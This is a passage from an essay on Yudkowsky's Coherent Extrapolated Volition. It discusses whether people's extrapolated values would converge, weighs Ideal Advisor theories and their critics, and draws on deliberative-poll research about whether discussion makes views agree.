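Yudkowsky gives several reasons why extrapolated wishes might agree more than present ones. Many disputes rest on different guesses about the facts or on poor solutions to a problem, and would end if people knew more and thought faster. Others come from impulses that people wish were weaker. In one example, Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves it out of his extrapolated wishes, and he and Steve no longer disagree about whether Steve should live.

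Yudkowsky also argues that hatreds cancel out while kindness adds up. Israelis and Palestinians may wish each other harm, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King wished everyone well, so their wishes reinforce each other. Suppose humanity consists of ten peoples of equal size, and each wants to ruin a different one of the others. Each plan is supported by 10% of humanity and opposed by the 10% it would ruin. If a few people in each of the ten wish everyone well, nothing cancels their wishes.

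This works only if the hatreds have different targets. For centuries, peoples across Europe who agreed on little else persecuted Jews and Roma. If 60% of a population wants to expel a group that makes up 1% of it, the hostile wishes add up too, and the victims are too few to cancel them. Animals can't cancel any hostile wishes if the reference population excludes them.

CEV also extrapolates people's wishes to be better, which can make people less alike. A duellist who wishes he were braver and a monk who wishes he were meeker would have less in common if both succeeded. Yudkowsky accepts that someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to become may be unpredictable in millions of later choices. He adds that a wish to be better can also make a choice predictable, as when someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City would certainly choose Australia if they were nicer.

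### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far an AI can rely on an extrapolated wish, and expects better theory to replace them.

- Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. For example, a person may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself. Someone might not want a banana if they got one, but complain if they didn't.
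- Distance, the difficulty of explaining the wish to the person now, has a middle range as well as the two extremes. It covers wishes that would seem obvious only after long education and argument.

He doesn't want the AI to force people's wishes into agreement, and he accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, it should keep their options open.

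He also suggests that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Later in the essay he is less sure that the starting procedure should include such rules. If it does, the choice of population matters less for avoiding disasters than for choosing goals, because people from almost any period would probably object to human extinction but might never agree on what to do with a galaxy.

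Yudkowsky admits that different starting definitions of volition may lead to different "self-consistent attractors", end states that stop changing because they meet their own standards. The reference population is part of any such definition, so choosing a different population could also lead to a different end state. He suggests that the AI could compare the possible end states and check whether one is clearly best. If several remain, each best by its own standard, he would accept any that was a nice place to live, even if a bird chirping outside the programmers' window had determined which one humanity got.

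The last row of the table could arise if people tend to follow the majority around them, so that support settles at 80% if it starts above half and at 20% if it starts below. The living would then end up at 80% and both earlier periods at 20%. If the tipping point were 30% instead of half, the recent past would also move to 80%, and support among everyone would be 44%. The policy would pass only if the tipping point were below 10%, so that the distant past moved to 80% as well. Nobody knows whether real moral questions have tipping points, or where they lie.

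Accepting any of several end states is reasonable if people today would consider all of them good. But the approval of the people who reach an end state doesn't show that people today would approve of it, since contented slaveholders could approve of their own society too.

### Why historical trends are not enough

Past populations might help show where the present one is heading. A reader asked Yudkowsky whether the AI would treat the wishes of current and historical people as data and extend the trends it found. He answered that he had in mind a detailed model of each person, which the AI would use to estimate what that person would think if they gained new knowledge, reflected for a year, or grew up for another fifty years.

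The two methods can give opposite results. If people have spent less time with their cousins each decade since 1900, a trend line predicts that they will eventually stop seeing them. But a model of one woman's mind might show that she misses her cousins and would visit them if she thought about it.

Yudkowsky's answer makes it much harder to extrapolate the values of the dead, because the AI needs a model of each mind and most of the dead left no evidence about theirs. He allows for rough models, since many details of individual minds may only add to the spread. The AI might only need to be 99% sure that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to a proposal. It could perhaps reach that standard for people it can interview, but for Roman farmers it would have to rely on models based mostly on other people's writing.

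### Small differences that grow

Even one person may not have a single set of extrapolated values. Someone who reads a persuasive defence of utilitarianism at 19 and the Stoics at 40 may end up with different values than if they had read the same books in the opposite order, because each view affects which later arguments seem convincing. If a novel turns most of its readers into egoists without telling them anything false, it is unclear whether a generous person's extrapolated self should read it, since the person would regard the change as brainwashing beforehand but as insight afterwards.

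Whole cultures are even harder to predict, because people's changes of mind affect one another. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every ten years. If the AI's starting information is ten times as accurate, the forecast stays useful for only about 33 years longer, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. Information a thousand times as accurate adds about a century. The forecast also has to cover what people will invent, and the AI couldn't predict an invention in detail without inventing it itself.

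Unpredictability can make the starting point less important. Suppose two populations start 10 units apart and their values drift at random, like the unanchored values in the earlier example. The gap still matters after 100 steps, when each has typically moved 10 units, but it hardly matters after 10,000, when each has typically moved 100. The choice of population then matters little, even though the two populations haven't come to agree. This doesn't solve the designer's problem, because the AI's goal now depends mostly on luck.

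The AI could avoid much of this by extrapolating only a moderate distance. For example, it could estimate what people would want if they were twice as intelligent and thought for ten times as long. Repeated attempts may give similar answers, even if extrapolating further would never converge on a final answer. But less extrapolation also preserves more of the original differences between populations.

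A designer might accept one of the possible results at random, reasoning that nearly all of them would be far better than the world today. This is plausible for disease and poverty, which people with very different values want to end. *An even deeper atheism* explains why it might fail for other things. People's values might diverge on reflection, and the more exactly right a powerful AI's goal has to be, the more it matters who sets it. Suppose one person cares most about pleasure and another about achievement. Both would build a hospital today. But if each had a galaxy to fill, the first might fill it with minds in constant bliss and the second with minds that struggle with difficult mathematics, and each might think the other had wasted nearly all of theirs.

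### Advice from an ideal self

Philosophers discussed similar problems well before CEV. Rosati (1995) uses the name "Ideal Advisor" accounts for a family of theories that Henry Sidgwick suggested and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed. On these theories, what is good for a person is roughly what a fully informed version of them, the advisor, would want for them, not what the advisor would want for itself. For example, a woman who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, even though her advisor already knows.

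Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post that crazy88 co-wrote, applies four of his objections to CEV:

- People's outlooks change, so a woman has one advisor at 20 and another at 60, and the two may disagree.
- Some lives make sense only from the inside, and living one can make a person unable to judge another fairly. An advisor could live each life with no memory of the others and then recover all the memories at once. But remembering life as a nun with a gambler's memories as well is very different from living as a nun.
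- Recovering so many memories might drive the advisor mad.
- After such a rich existence, the advisor might find an ordinary human life so poor that it would think the person better off dead.

The post answers with a version of Bostrom's parliament. The AI simulates many versions of one person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and lets some of them vote and trade. This avoids the first three objections, because the versions have a way to settle disagreements and none has to live every life. The post concedes that the fourth may still apply.

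Yudkowsky replied to Sobel in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He doubts that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, but that is no reason to give him any. He suspects that the fourth objection comes from people's tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. An advisor with that tendency sees an ordinary life as a terrible loss compared with its own. If the AI has the advisor judge outcomes directly, the advisor will see that small improvements could bring the person great joy.

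His reply to the fourth objection is convincing, but the heroin example shows that someone has to decide which later selves are good judges. The parliament has the same problem. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, a parliament selected at random would consist mostly of mad people. Another commenter asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when nobody accepts it as the final answer to conflicts between people. A designer who extrapolates a single person therefore has to choose which versions of that person count, from which ages and with what weight, which is much like choosing a reference population.

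Murphy (1999) also reports Sobel's point that the limits a full-information theory removes are part of what makes people value things as they do. A man may treasure a last summer with his dying mother because he can't have another. An advisor with unlimited time and perfect memory might not see what was special about it.

Rosati asks why a person should listen to such an advisor. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, gives the example of a man who keeps pointing out his friends' faults. To understand how this hurts them, his advisor needs empathy that the man lacks, and the man may not care what someone with that empathy wants. Rosati also argues that an advisor who could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an insensitive one would have to be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

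Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown such an advisor to be impossible, and that only evidence can settle whether people would care about its advice. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counts a person's ideals among their motives, so if the blunt man wishes he were kinder, he already has a reason to listen. Loeb (1995) thinks philosophers should abandon the full-information approach.

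Norlin also separates how much the advisors know from whether they agree, two questions that people often confuse. Two advisors could know everything and still want different things. One remedy he mentions is to limit each advisor to what the person is capable of knowing. This keeps the advisor closer to the person, but also makes the result depend more on who that person is.

Rosati's worry is greatest for people from the distant past. Before a farmer from 1200 could judge gene editing, he would need to learn to read, study biology and get used to a world without famine. By then his opinion might depend more on his education than on who he was before it. If the AI gave people from every period the same education and they all came to agree, their agreement might only reflect what they had been taught.

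### Who designs the course of reflection

Designers who plan that education have to make value judgments. For example, they might have people reflect while calm. Someone who thinks anger reveals injustice would object, and no fact about the world settles which of them is right.

They could instead let each person choose how to reflect. This respects the person's wishes, but a man who listens only to his own preacher might choose to hear nobody else for a thousand years. He might also hold conflicting views about how to reflect, or come to regret his choice.

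The designers might then ask how he would choose to reflect if he were wiser, but they would first need a way to make him wiser. They can't solve this by picking a method that people approve of after going through it, because too many methods pass that test. The sect that isolates and drugs its recruits may also leave them grateful for the treatment.

A better test would put the same people through several very different kinds of reflection and see whether the results agreed. If they did, the AI could repeat the test with people from different periods. Agreement across both methods and populations would be much better evidence than agreement under one method, though all the methods might still share a mistake.

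### What happens when people deliberate

Deliberation experiments give some direct evidence about whether people agree more after learning and discussion. In a deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample of people and bring them together, often for a weekend. The participants read balanced briefing papers, discuss them in small groups with a moderator, question experts and then answer the survey again.

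Fishkin and colleagues held a deliberative poll with more than 500 American voters in 2019. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. The two parties moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. This gives some support to the idea that reflection makes people's views converge.

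Results from many polls are less encouraging. In 2022, Robert Luskin and colleagues reported only a faint tendency for people's views to become more alike within small groups, based on 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. In a 2013 study of such polls, Christian List and colleagues found that people generally didn't agree more about the answer, but did come closer to arranging the options along the same scale, for example from the least government spending to the most. That makes a vote easier to interpret, but its result still depends on who takes part.

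People who deliberate only with others like themselves can move further apart. In an experiment David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie reported in 2007, people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups drawn from their own city. Most groups became more extreme, and the two cities ended up further apart. These groups had no balanced briefing papers or trained moderators, which may explain part of the difference from deliberative polls.

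It may matter whether the AI extrapolates populations together or separately. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include people's influence on one another, because nobody grows up in isolation. If the AI divided everyone who has ever lived into mixed groups of 14 and extrapolated each group together, each would have about one living member, five from the recent past and eight from the distant past. The living member might persuade the others or give in to them. If people from each period reflected separately, they might only strengthen the views they already shared.

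Decades of study needn't produce agreement on moral questions. Professional philosophers still disagree, though they may do so unusually often because their profession rewards new arguments. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, about 32% favoured or leaned towards theories based on duty, 31% theories based on consequences and 37% theories based on character. About 48% thought it permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances, while about 45% favoured a vegetarian or vegan diet. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgments as much as other people's, and also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards.

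All this evidence comes from living people, most of whom share a country or a profession, while extrapolation might cover centuries of thought by far more capable minds. Researchers could learn more by taking random samples of people from countries with very different values, such as Sweden and Pakistan, and giving them the same material and a year to discuss it, some in mixed groups and others only with people from their own country. If the gap between the countries hardly narrowed, a designer would have little reason to expect extrapolation to bring people from 1200 and 2026 into agreement. If it narrowed a lot, the same might be true of people from different centuries, but researchers couldn't test that on people from 1200.
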